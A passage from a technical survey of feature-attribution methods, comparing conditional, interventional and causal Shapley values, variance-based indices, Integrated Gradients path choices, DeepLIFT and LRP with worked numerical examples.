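This result is consistent with the null-player axiom, although it seems to contradict it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows why with an even simpler case, in which two binary features are always equal, each value occurs half of the time, and again f = x1. At (1, 1) the total is 1/2, and conditioning gives 1/4 to each feature. The axiom gives a zero share to players that add nothing to the game, but x2 does add something, because observing it changes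 the expected output. The axiom doesn't refer to f, so x2 can receive a share even though f ignores it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore state a separate "Dummy" axiom, which applies the same rule to the model itself, so that a feature the model ignores must get a share of zero. Conditional Shapley values violate this axiom. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features have no weight, but all seven received non-zero conditional shares. They warn that in fairness checks, a model that ignores a forbidden feature may look as if it uses it.

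Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model of five-year mortality, using US health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Adding body-mass index to the list of features to explain gave it a clear conditional share and lowered the relative importance of the other features. Conditional shares thus depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the model is fixed. In the example f = x1, the share of x1 is 1 if the list omits x2 and 1 − a/2 if the list includes x2.

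Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional shares to detect proxies for sensitive features. A bank may exclude such a feature from its model while other inputs stand in for it, and the excluded feature's conditional share would reveal this. They concede that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find these proxies.

### Implausible inputs or estimated distributions

The main objection to interventional values is that they require the model's output at inputs that don't occur. Suppose the two normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and x1 is 1. Then x2 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. The interventional average draws x2 from the whole population, so about one draw in six is below −1, more than four of these standard deviations below that mean. A linear model behaves the same way there as anywhere else, but a neural network has had no training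 data in that region, and its outputs there may be arbitrary.

Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, argue that the interventional approach gives implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional approach. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it with conditional expectations but computed unconditional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation was right and that attempts to "improve" it are mistaken.

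They distinguish the features of a real person from the numbers typed into a program. The question is what caused the program's output, and only the typed numbers did. One can change any of these numbers without changing the others, however age and employment are related in the world. Setting some inputs by hand and letting the rest vary as they naturally do gives the interventional value function, and this requires no knowledge of how the real features influence one another.

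The two binary features that are always equal make the disagreement concrete. On every case that occurs, the models x1, x2 and x1·x2 give the same output. Their shares at (1, 1) are:

| Model | Interventional shares | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x1·x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Conditional values are the same for all three models, which is a serious defect for an auditor who needs to know whether a program reads x2. Interventional values differ between the models, but only because they depend on outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), inputs that never occur in real cases. Someone who cares only about real cases has good reason to treat the three models as the same.

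Conditional values also require the analyst to estimate how the absent features are distributed given every subset of present ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies this requirement as the disadvantage of conditional values and describes the debate over when to use each version as ongoing.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate, which averages the output over the training cases that match x exactly on the features in S, can fail badly. If every value in x is unique, as is common with continuous measurements, only x itself matches. Whichever feature enters first then gets the entire total and the others get nothing, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to give all ten features equal shares. Accepting near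 matches helps, but the shares then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to set that threshold.

Assuming that the features follow a normal distribution avoids the problem of matching. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues then need only the features' means and covariances. The exact calculation still covers all subsets, but that part is the same for every individual, so they do it once for the whole dataset. The assumption is a strong one, and if it is wrong, the shares will be wrong too, even though they still sum to the total.

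### "True to the model or true to the data"

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model, meaning they describe what it computes, while conditional values are true to the data because they reflect what the features reveal about one another. Two experiments support the distinction.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by one type of Shapley value and then set up to ten of them, in that order, to the population average. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much further than the other type's did. This result follows almost by definition, because in a linear model an interventional share is exactly the change in the score from setting that feature to its mean. The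 experiment confirms that interventional values measure the effect of such changes on the score, but it doesn't show that real applicants could make them, since changing income, for instance, may change other features as well.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, at every cutoff. If the lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one, conditioning gives the dropped gene some of the credit.

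Part of this advantage comes from the choice of model. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, and found that its interventional values reflected the correlations better than those for the lasso. Researchers who want to learn about the world rather than a particular model can therefore change the model as well as the value function.

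The distinction settles much of the dispute, because many disagreements are about which question to ask, but it doesn't make the shares easier to read. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.5, a report may list shares of 1 and 3 or of 1.5 and 2.5. Both pairs sum to 4, and a reader who doesn't know the value function can't tell what either pair means. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise, manifold-aware Shapley values, which keep the interventional quantity but fill in absent features only in ways that produce plausible inputs.

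### Adding causal knowledge

Conditioning treats the correlation between x1 and x2 symmetrically, because each input is informative about the other. The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues instead add causes before their effects. If x1 causes x2 in the linear example, x1 gets 1 + 3a and x2 gets 3 − 3a.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the value function instead and can keep all orderings. It asks what the expected output would be if someone set the real features in S to their values and the consequences spread to the other features. This differs from the intervention of Janzing and colleagues, who change the program's inputs and let nothing spread. When feature i joins a subset, the paper splits the change in output into two parts:

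- The direct effect is the change from using the new value of feature i, with the distribution of the features still absent held as it was.
- The indirect effect is the further change that occurs because setting feature i shifts the distribution of those absent features.

Interventional values contain only direct effects. Suppose that x2 equals a·x1 plus independent noise. The direct effect of x1 is 1 in both orderings. Its indirect effect is 3a if x1 enters first and 0 if it enters second, because x2 then already has its final value. The average is 1 + 1.5a. Other causal graphs that fit the same correlation lead to other shares:

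| Rule | x1 | x2 | At a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Conditional | 1 + a | 3 − a | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Asymmetric, x1 first | 1 + 3a | 3 − 3a | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| Causal, x1 causes x2 | 1 + 1.5a | 3 − 1.5a | 1.75 and 2.25 |
| Causal, x2 causes x1 | 1 − 0.5a | 3 + 0.5a | 0.75 and 3.25 |
| Causal, hidden common cause | 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 |

Every row sums to 4. The last three rows describe the same model and the same joint distribution of inputs, so the analyst can't tell which of them is right from the data or the sum, and needs to know the causal graph from another source.

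In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) assign credit to the edges of a causal graph instead of to a list of features. They argue that any method that assigns credit to the nodes fails to explain the whole graph. They prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies a version of the Shapley axioms for such graphs. In the linear example with x1 causing x2, the direct edge from x1 to the output gets 1 and the edge from x2 to the output gets 3. Of that 3, 3a reaches x2 from x1 and 3 − 3a comes from the noise. Most of the rows in the table above combine these numbers into two shares in different ways.

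### Causal Integrated Gradients

Causal Shapley values take a lot of computation, and the original paper tested them on only seven features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to models with thousands of inputs. It starts from Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It then divides each feature's movement along the line into a part that the feature's causal parents predict and a remainder. The parents get credit for the predicted part, and the feature keeps credit for the remainder. In the linear example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and x1 causing x2, x1 predicts a fraction a of the movement in x2. The shares are therefore 1 + 3a for x1 and 3 − 3a for x2, the same as the asymmetric values.

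Completeness holds because the two parts of each feature's movement add up to the whole movement, so the shares have the same sum as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, which is the total. This is true even if the predictions are inaccurate or the causal graph is wrong. In practice, there is a small numerical error. On synthetic data with 100 steps along the line, the sum of the shares differed from the total by 0.14% to 0.20% on average, and doubling the number of steps roughly halved the error.

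Michiels and colleagues tested what happens when the graph is wrong, using simulated gene-activity data in which a known set of regulator genes drives the outcome. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking 100, the method scored about 98 with the true graph. Reversing a quarter of the edges among the driving genes lowered the score to 79, and reversing three quarters lowered it to 51. Adding false edges did little harm, probably because the fitted model learned to ignore them. None of these errors affects completeness, so checking the sum of the shares would not reveal even a badly wrong graph.

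Interaction among a feature's causal parents is another source of error. The model that predicts each feature from its parents adds up one contribution per parent, so it can't represent parents that act jointly. Michiels and colleagues measured the resulting bias by comparing indirect effects computed with the true mechanism to those computed with the fitted one. The comparison covered 31 features whose two parents interact and 33 with purely linear mechanisms.

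| | Parents interact | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute correlation between the error and the product of the parents | 0.574 | 0.086 |
| Features where that correlation was significant | 93.5% | 18.2% |
| Median error relative to the true indirect effect | 0.286 | 0.288 |

Interaction makes the error rise and fall systematically with the product of the two parents. It does not increase the typical error, which was about 29% for both interacting and linear parents. Michiels and colleagues attribute the error common to both groups to causes such as limited training. When they removed one of the parents from the graph, the median error rose to 74% for interacting parents and 79% for linear ones, so in this test a missing cause hurt accuracy much more than a missing interaction. In all these cases, the error shifts credit between a parent's indirect share and the child's own share without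 changing the total.

On the benchmarks with known causes, the method ranked upstream causes better than ordinary Integrated Gradients and conditional Shapley values did. By design, it also gives credit to features the model does not use. Michiels and colleagues describe it as true to the data and advise against using it to debug a model.

### Shares of variance

The methods so far explain one output at a time. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the output's variance across the whole population comes from each input, usually with a pair of Sobol indices. The first-order index of feature i is the share of variance explained by knowing xi alone, Var(E[f | xi]) / Var(f). The total index is the share that remains unexplained when one knows every input except xi.

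When the inputs are independent, the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes f as a constant plus one term for every group of features, where each term averages to zero over any one of its features. The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of f. For f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with independent standard normal inputs, the terms are x1, x2 and x1·x2. Each has variance 1, so f has variance 3. The first-order indices are 1/3 each and sum to 2/3 because they omit the interaction, while the total indices are 2/3 each and sum to 4/3 because both include it.

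Correlation breaks this pattern. Let f = x1 + x2, where the inputs have correlation r. The variance of f is 2 + 2r. Knowing x1 also reveals something about x2, so the expected output is (1 + r)·x1, which has variance (1 + r)². Dividing this by the variance of f gives a first-order index of (1 + r)/2 for each feature. Once x2 is known, the variance left in x1 is 1 − r², which gives a total index of (1 − r)/2.

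| Model and inputs | First-order indices, sum | Total indices, sum | Shapley effects, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x1·x2, independent | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| x1 + x2, correlation r | 1 + r | 1 − r | 1 |

In the additive model, positive correlation makes the first-order indices sum to more than 1 and the total indices to less than 1. Each feature's total index is then smaller than its first-order index, which can't happen with independent inputs. Negative correlation is harder to notice because it can look like an interaction. At r = −1/3, each feature has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, the same as in x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with independent inputs, so these indices can't distinguish the two cases. Correlation can also hide the interaction in x1 + x2 + x1·x2, since the first-order indices sum to 1 when the inputs have a correlation of about 0.29.

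Shapley effects avoid the gap because they are the Shapley values of a game in which v(S) is the fraction of the total variance explained by the features in S. They sum to 1 for any model and any correlation, and they are never negative, because knowing another feature can't reduce the explained variance. In both examples in the table, each feature gets 1/2, which is half of an interaction in one case and half of an overlap in the other, so Shapley effects alone can't distinguish the two.

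### Covariance terms and disentangled features

Another option is to report the overlap. When the parts of an additive model are correlated, its variance is the sum of their separate variances plus a covariance term for each pair. For x1 + 3·x2 with a correlation of 0.6, the variance is

1 + 9 + 2·3·0.6 = 13.6

so the overlap accounts for 3.6. One can leave it as a separate entry, which makes clear that it comes from the data and not from an interaction in the model. One can also give half of it to each feature, for shares of 2.8 and 10.8. The halves can produce odd results when correlation is negative. At −0.5 the covariance term is −3, and x1 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 of a total variance of 7.

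The separate entry is clear only because we know the parts, x1 and 3·x2. Tan and colleagues point out that when the components of an additive model are correlated, the model has no unique additive explanation. In the extreme case where x1 and x2 are always equal, x1 + 3·x2 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 give the same output on all the data, but the variances and covariance terms of their parts differ.

In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) instead remove the correlation before measuring importance. They first examine two common measures, the loss in accuracy from omitting a feature and the loss from replacing it with a random draw consistent with the other features. For squared error, they show that both estimate the same quantity, the total Sobol index before division by the variance. This quantity tends to zero for each of two near-duplicate features. Du and colleagues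 consider that appropriate for choosing which features to collect, since a duplicate is redundant, but not for explaining how correlated features carry a signal.

Their method has three steps. It maps the correlated features to independent hidden coordinates, measures the importance of each coordinate, and then passes that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each one responds to each coordinate. For a linear model with normal inputs, the result is a classical division of explained variance that Genizi published in 1993. With x1 + 3·x2 and a correlation of 0.6, the two hidden coordinates have importances of 3.6 and 10. The first feature takes 90% of its variance from the first coordinate and 10% from the second, and the second feature does the reverse:

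x1: 0.9·3.6 + 0.1·10 = 4.24

x2: 0.1·3.6 + 0.9·10 = 9.36

These sum to 13.6. For two features in a linear model with normal inputs, they also equal the Shapley effects multiplied by the variance. Like conditional Shapley values, they give credit to features the model doesn't use. For example, if f = x1 and the correlation is the same, x2 receives 0.18 of a variance of 1.

The shares depend on the map, and many maps produce independent coordinates. Another map uses x1 itself as the first coordinate and the part of x2 that x1 doesn't predict as the second. Their importances are then 7.84 and 5.76 instead of 3.6 and 10, with the same sum. Du and colleagues therefore define their measure relative to a fixed map.

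Removing correlation also does not remove interactions. A hidden coordinate's importance includes every variance term that involves it, so Du and colleagues find that the scores sum to the total variance if the function is additive in the hidden coordinates. Otherwise, each interaction counts once for every coordinate in it, as with removal effects. For example, if the inputs of x1 + x2 + x1·x2 are already independent and the map leaves them unchanged, each coordinate scores 2, so the scores sum to 4 while the total variance is 3.

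## Attributions summed along a path from a baseline

With a single baseline, the Shapley value uses only inputs in which every feature has either its baseline value or its final value. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also uses the values in between. It moves all the features gradually from their baseline values to their final values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way.

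### Completeness from the fundamental theorem of calculus

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which the output changes when xi moves and the other features stay still. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t·(x − x′), where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and gives feature i the share

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) dt

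This is the distance the feature moves, multiplied by the average of its partial derivative along the line. To see that the shares are complete, apply the chain rule to the output along the line:

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σ over i of (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi(γ(t))

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right side becomes the sum of the shares, and the left side becomes the total, f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof makes no assumption about how the features interact.

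Completeness requires f to be smooth enough. Sundararajan and colleagues asked only that f be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so its single feature would get a share of 0 and leave a residual of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two conditions that suit common networks. The output must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and f must be differentiable at almost every point of the path.

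The second condition can fail for max(x1, x2), which has no gradient where x1 = x2, so its Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) don't exist. At the input (1, 1.01), x2 is larger all along the line from the baseline and gets the whole total, while at (1.01, 1) the total goes to x1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that max functions and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero) can cause such jumps, but a model whose gradient changes at a limited rate can't have them.

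In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, which leaves a small numerical error in the sum.

### How the path divides an interaction

The same proof works for any piecewise smooth route from the baseline to the input. The share of feature i is then

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) · γi′(t) dt

where γi′(t) is the speed at which feature i moves. A method of this kind is a path method, and all path methods are complete.

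The function f = x1²·x2 increases by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its partial derivatives are 2·x1·x2 for x1 and x1² for x2. On the straight line both features equal t, so their shares are the integrals of 2t² and t² from 0 to 1, which are 2/3 and 1/3. If x1 moves first, the output doesn't change because x2 is still 0, so x1's share is 0. The output then rises by 1 when x2 moves, so x2's share is 1. If x2 moves first, the two shares are swapped.

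| Route | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Along the curved route x2 = x1^k, the shares are 2/(2 + k) and k/(2 + k), so choosing k appropriately can produce any split in which both shares are positive. For the simpler function x1·x2, Lerma and Lucas draw the route as a curve across a unit square. The share of x1 is the area under the curve and the share of x2 is the area above it, so the shares always sum to 1.

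The choice of path affects the attributions only when features interact. In an additive model, the derivative with respect to xi depends on xi alone, so feature i gets fi(xi) − fi(x′i) on every path. In x1 + 2·x2·x3, x1 gets 1 on every path, and the path determines how the remaining 2 is split between x2 and x3. The straight line gives them 1 each, as the Shapley value does. Neither method shows that these two shares come from an interaction. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applies Integrated Gradients twice to recover the pairwise interaction terms.

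Completeness doesn't limit how large the individual shares can get. For f = x1·x2, suppose the path first runs once around the square, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and then goes through (0, 1) to its endpoint (1, 1). The lap adds 1 to the share of x1 and subtracts 1 from the share of x2, so the shares are 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Each further lap changes the shares by the same amounts, and their sum remains 1.

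A monotone path, along which no feature reverses direction, rules this out. Non-monotone paths are still useful when Integrated Gradients assigns shares to neurons inside a network, because a neuron's activity may rise and fall while the input moves in a straight line.

### The Aumann-Shapley rule

The straight-line path has a precedent in the economics of cost sharing, where the total cost of a common service must be divided among several customers with their own demands. The Aumann-Shapley rule, based on Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, charges each customer a price per unit. That price is the extra cost of one more unit, averaged as all demands grow from zero in fixed proportion. If features replace demands and the model's output replaces the cost, this rule is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

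The stepwise Shapley values of Belahcen and Mussard also approach the rule's attributions as the steps shrink. When many small steps are taken in random order, roughly the same fraction of each feature's steps has been taken at any point, so most orderings stay close to the straight line. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies on this convergence to justify training one explainer on data at several grid resolutions.

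Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides any product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents. For x1^100·x2, it attributes 100/101 of the total to x1, while the Shapley value attributes half. They consider the equal split naive, since the function multiplies by x1 a hundred times and by x2 only once.

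That argument depends on how the developer encodes the features. Suppose the model receives z = x1² instead of x1 and computes z·x2. Its output is the same for every input, but Integrated Gradients now gives each feature 1/2, because a straight line in z and x2 is the curve x2 = x1² in the original features. The same problem arises if one developer enters income and another enters its logarithm. The single-baseline Shapley value uses only the endpoints, so it gives each feature 1/2 in both encodings.

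### Disputed uniqueness proofs

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy four axioms:

- The shares are complete.
- The method is linear.
- A feature the model ignores gets zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same shares, a property called implementation invariance.

They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Symmetry here means that two features get equal shares if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same baseline value and the same final value. Both claims turned out to have gaps.

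The first claim relied on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and no customer has a negative share. These conditions can fail for a network, whose output can fall and whose attributions can be negative. *A Rigorous Study* notes that the theorem covers only monotone paths and averages over such paths. A looping path like the one above satisfies all four axioms, but it can give a negative attribution even when the output never falls as the features move towards their final values. No average over monotone paths can do that, so the claim is false in this form. *A Rigorous Study* also identifies the same error in a later proof by Sundararajan and Najmi.

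It corrects the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if moving any feature towards its final value never lowers the output. For smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and zero shares for features that don't affect the output exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. Such methods include Integrated Gradients, which uses one path, and the Shapley value, which averages over the n! paths that change one feature at a time.

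Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value, so the path may bend in all other cases. They give an example of a path that bends, but call it artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the shares unchanged. The path must then have the same shape for every baseline and input, up to stretching. Symmetry requires the features to move together in a straight line when they all go from 0 to 1, so the path must be straight for every other baseline and input too.

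This proof singles out Integrated Gradients only among methods that use one path. The Shapley value also preserves symmetry and ignores changes of units. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge it as an alternative and compare the two methods on min(x1, x2), from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to x1, which is the smaller feature along the whole path, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Their stronger argument against the Shapley value is that it takes too much computation, since an image of 100 × 100 pixels needs 10,000 model runs for a single ordering.

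Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give proofs that exclude the Shapley value, but each needs a more debatable axiom. One such axiom is proportionality, which requires the shares to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the proportional shares, 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality is reasonable for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that its axioms allow only one formula once the path is fixed, so the choice of path remains open.

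### Correlated inputs and paths that follow the data

Correlation between inputs affects whether a path passes through realistic points. If x1 and x2 are equal in every real case, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through plausible inputs, while the Shapley value needs the model's output at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if x2 always equals x1², the line's midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is unrealistic, because x2 should be 0.25 there. For the function x1²·x2, replacing the line with the curve x2 = x1² changes x1's share from 2/3 to 1/2 and x2's from 1/3 to 1/2.

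Researchers have proposed many other paths, some to stay near the data and some to avoid regions where the gradient is noisy. Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. According to *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Manifold Integrated Gradients takes the shortest path along a curved surface that approximates the data. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also take the shortest path, but they measure distance by how the model responds to its inputs. They report more faithful attributions than with the straight line on their benchmarks.

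According to *FRInGe* (2026), Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with small partial derivatives first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another method, IG², that does roughly the opposite and follows steep gradients.

These choices can change the shares a great deal. For x1²·x2, one possible path from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1) always moves the feature with the smaller derivative. The derivatives at the start are 0.02 for x1 and 0.01 for x2, so x2 moves first and reaches 1 before x1 moves. The shares are 0.99 for x1 and 0.009 for x2, compared with 0.666 and 0.333 on the straight line. Both pairs sum to the total change of 0.999. Attributions are also generally not linear when the path depends on the model, because the average of two models may have a different path from either model alone.

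Even when the path stays on the data, the shares depend on the model's behaviour elsewhere. If two features are always equal, the models f = x1 and f = x2 agree on all the data, but the shares along the line x1 = x2 are 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. They differ because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, which moves the input off the data. An advantage of using these derivatives is that a feature the model ignores has a derivative of zero everywhere, so it gets no credit however strongly it correlates with the others, unlike with conditional Shapley values.

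If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so it gets a share of zero even if the model recognises a blackbird by its colour. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. The shares then sum to f(x) minus the average output at those baselines.

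Changing the path or the baseline preserves completeness, but giving some points on the path more weight than others generally does not, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows. For x1²·x2, for example, weighting each point on the straight line by 2t, which averages 1, gives x1 a share of 1 and x2 a share of 1/2. These shares sum to 1.5, leaving a residual of −0.5.

### Gradient times input

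A cheaper method takes the gradient only at the final input and multiplies it by each feature's change from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input. If f is twice differentiable, a Taylor expansion around x gives the residual:

f(x) − f(x′) − Σ over i of (xi − x′i)·∂f/∂xi(x) = −½ · (x − x′)ᵀ H (x − x′)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between x′ and x. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1), the shares are 2 and 1, so the residual is 1 − 3 = −2.

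This residual includes curvature as well as interaction. The function x1² has only one feature, so it has no interaction, but at x1 = 1 gradient times input gives x1 a share of 2 when the total is 1. By contrast, x1 + 2·x2·x3 is linear in each feature separately, so gradient times input gives 1, 2 and 2, the same as removing each feature alone.

The method can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets an attribution of 0 and the residual is the full total of 1. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so x gets 2 · ½ = 1.

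*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that any complete and linear method that assigns zero to features the model ignores equals this gradient product plus the method's attribution of the Taylor remainder. For x1²·x2, the gradient products are 2 and 1, and Integrated Gradients adds corrections of −4/3 and −2/3. If small changes in the model also cause only small changes in the method's attributions, the size of the correction is bounded by a quantity that grows with the number of features and the model's largest curvature. In a nearly linear model, all such methods therefore give nearly the same attributions.

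### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards through the network and are designed to conserve a quantity at each layer. DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the input and records how much each unit changes. Its Rescale rule replaces each activation function with a single slope, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, and multiplies these slopes backwards through the network to the features. LRP starts with f(x) at the output and divides each unit's amount among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to the unit's sum.

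Two small networks show where this works and where it fails:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input and differ only in where they subtract 1. This −1 is a bias, a constant that a unit adds regardless of its inputs. Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so LRP and DeepLIFT divide the same total for both.

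| Method | Shares in A | Shares in B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 0 |
| LRP, bias gets a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | −1 |
| LRP, bias gets no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | −1 |

DeepLIFT loses no attribution to biases, because each bias is the same in both runs and cancels in the subtraction. But the shares depend on how the network computes its output. In A, the input to the last ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. In B, both go from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this dependence to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for slopes over finite steps. Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps become small.

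In LRP, biases can receive some of the relevance, so the features' shares may not sum to the output. The last unit of A adds 3, −1 and −1 to get 1, and the first −1 is the bias. If the bias gets its proportional share, it receives −1 and the features' shares sum to 2, which keeps the total at 1. Leaving the bias out of the division makes the features' shares sum to 1. Their shares then include the bias's effect, in a way that depends on where the bias is in the network, as the difference between A and B shows.

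Some versions of LRP also leave part of the output unattributed because they add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. With ε = 0.25, the denominator in A is 1.25 instead of 1. The features get 2.4 and −0.8 and the bias gets −0.8, which sum to 0.8 and leave 0.2 unassigned.

The methods largely agree on ReLU networks without biases. Sarpong and Commey note that the ε version of LRP matches gradient times input on these networks (the match becomes exact only as ε shrinks to zero). Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is constant along the line from a baseline of zero to the input, and Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as gradient times input wherever that gradient exists. Gradient times input then has a residual of zero even if the features interact strongly, as in ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, which has no biases and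 equals max(x1, x2) for non-negative inputs.

Multiplication inside the network needs its own rule because a product has no separate parts to divide in proportion. In a transformer, attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. Suppose a weight goes from 1 at the baseline to 2 at the input, while the activation it multiplies goes from 3 to 5. The product goes from 3 to 10, a change of 7. Treating the weight as a constant 2 gives the activation an attribution of 2 · (5 − 3) = 4 and leaves a residual of 3, the effect of the change in the weight.

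## Reporting interactions as separate terms

An explanation can also give interactions their own entries instead of dividing them among the features. Because a full list can be very long, most methods set a maximum order k and report numbers only for groups of at most k features. The usual choice is k = 2, which covers single features and pairs.

Order 2 is enough for x1 + 2·x2·x3, but not for

f = x1·x2·x3

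at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The total is 1, and all of it comes from the interaction term of the three features together. A list of singles and pairs has no entry for this term, and the methods below differ mainly in where they put it.

### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest of these methods measures how two features interact in every possible context. If T is a set of other features that are already present, the interaction of i and j in that context is

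δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

With T empty, this is the pair's interaction term from inclusion-exclusion. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, is a weighted average over all T:

Σ over T without i and j of [|T|!·(n − |T| − 2)!/(n − 1)!] · δij(T)

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes an equivalent calculation. The index for i and j is the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus its Shapley value in a game where j is always absent. In the product, if x2 is always present, the remaining game is x1·x3 and x1 gets 1/2. If x2 is always absent, the output stays at 0 and x1 gets 0. The index for x1 and x2 is therefore 1/2, and by symmetry the other two pairs have the same index.

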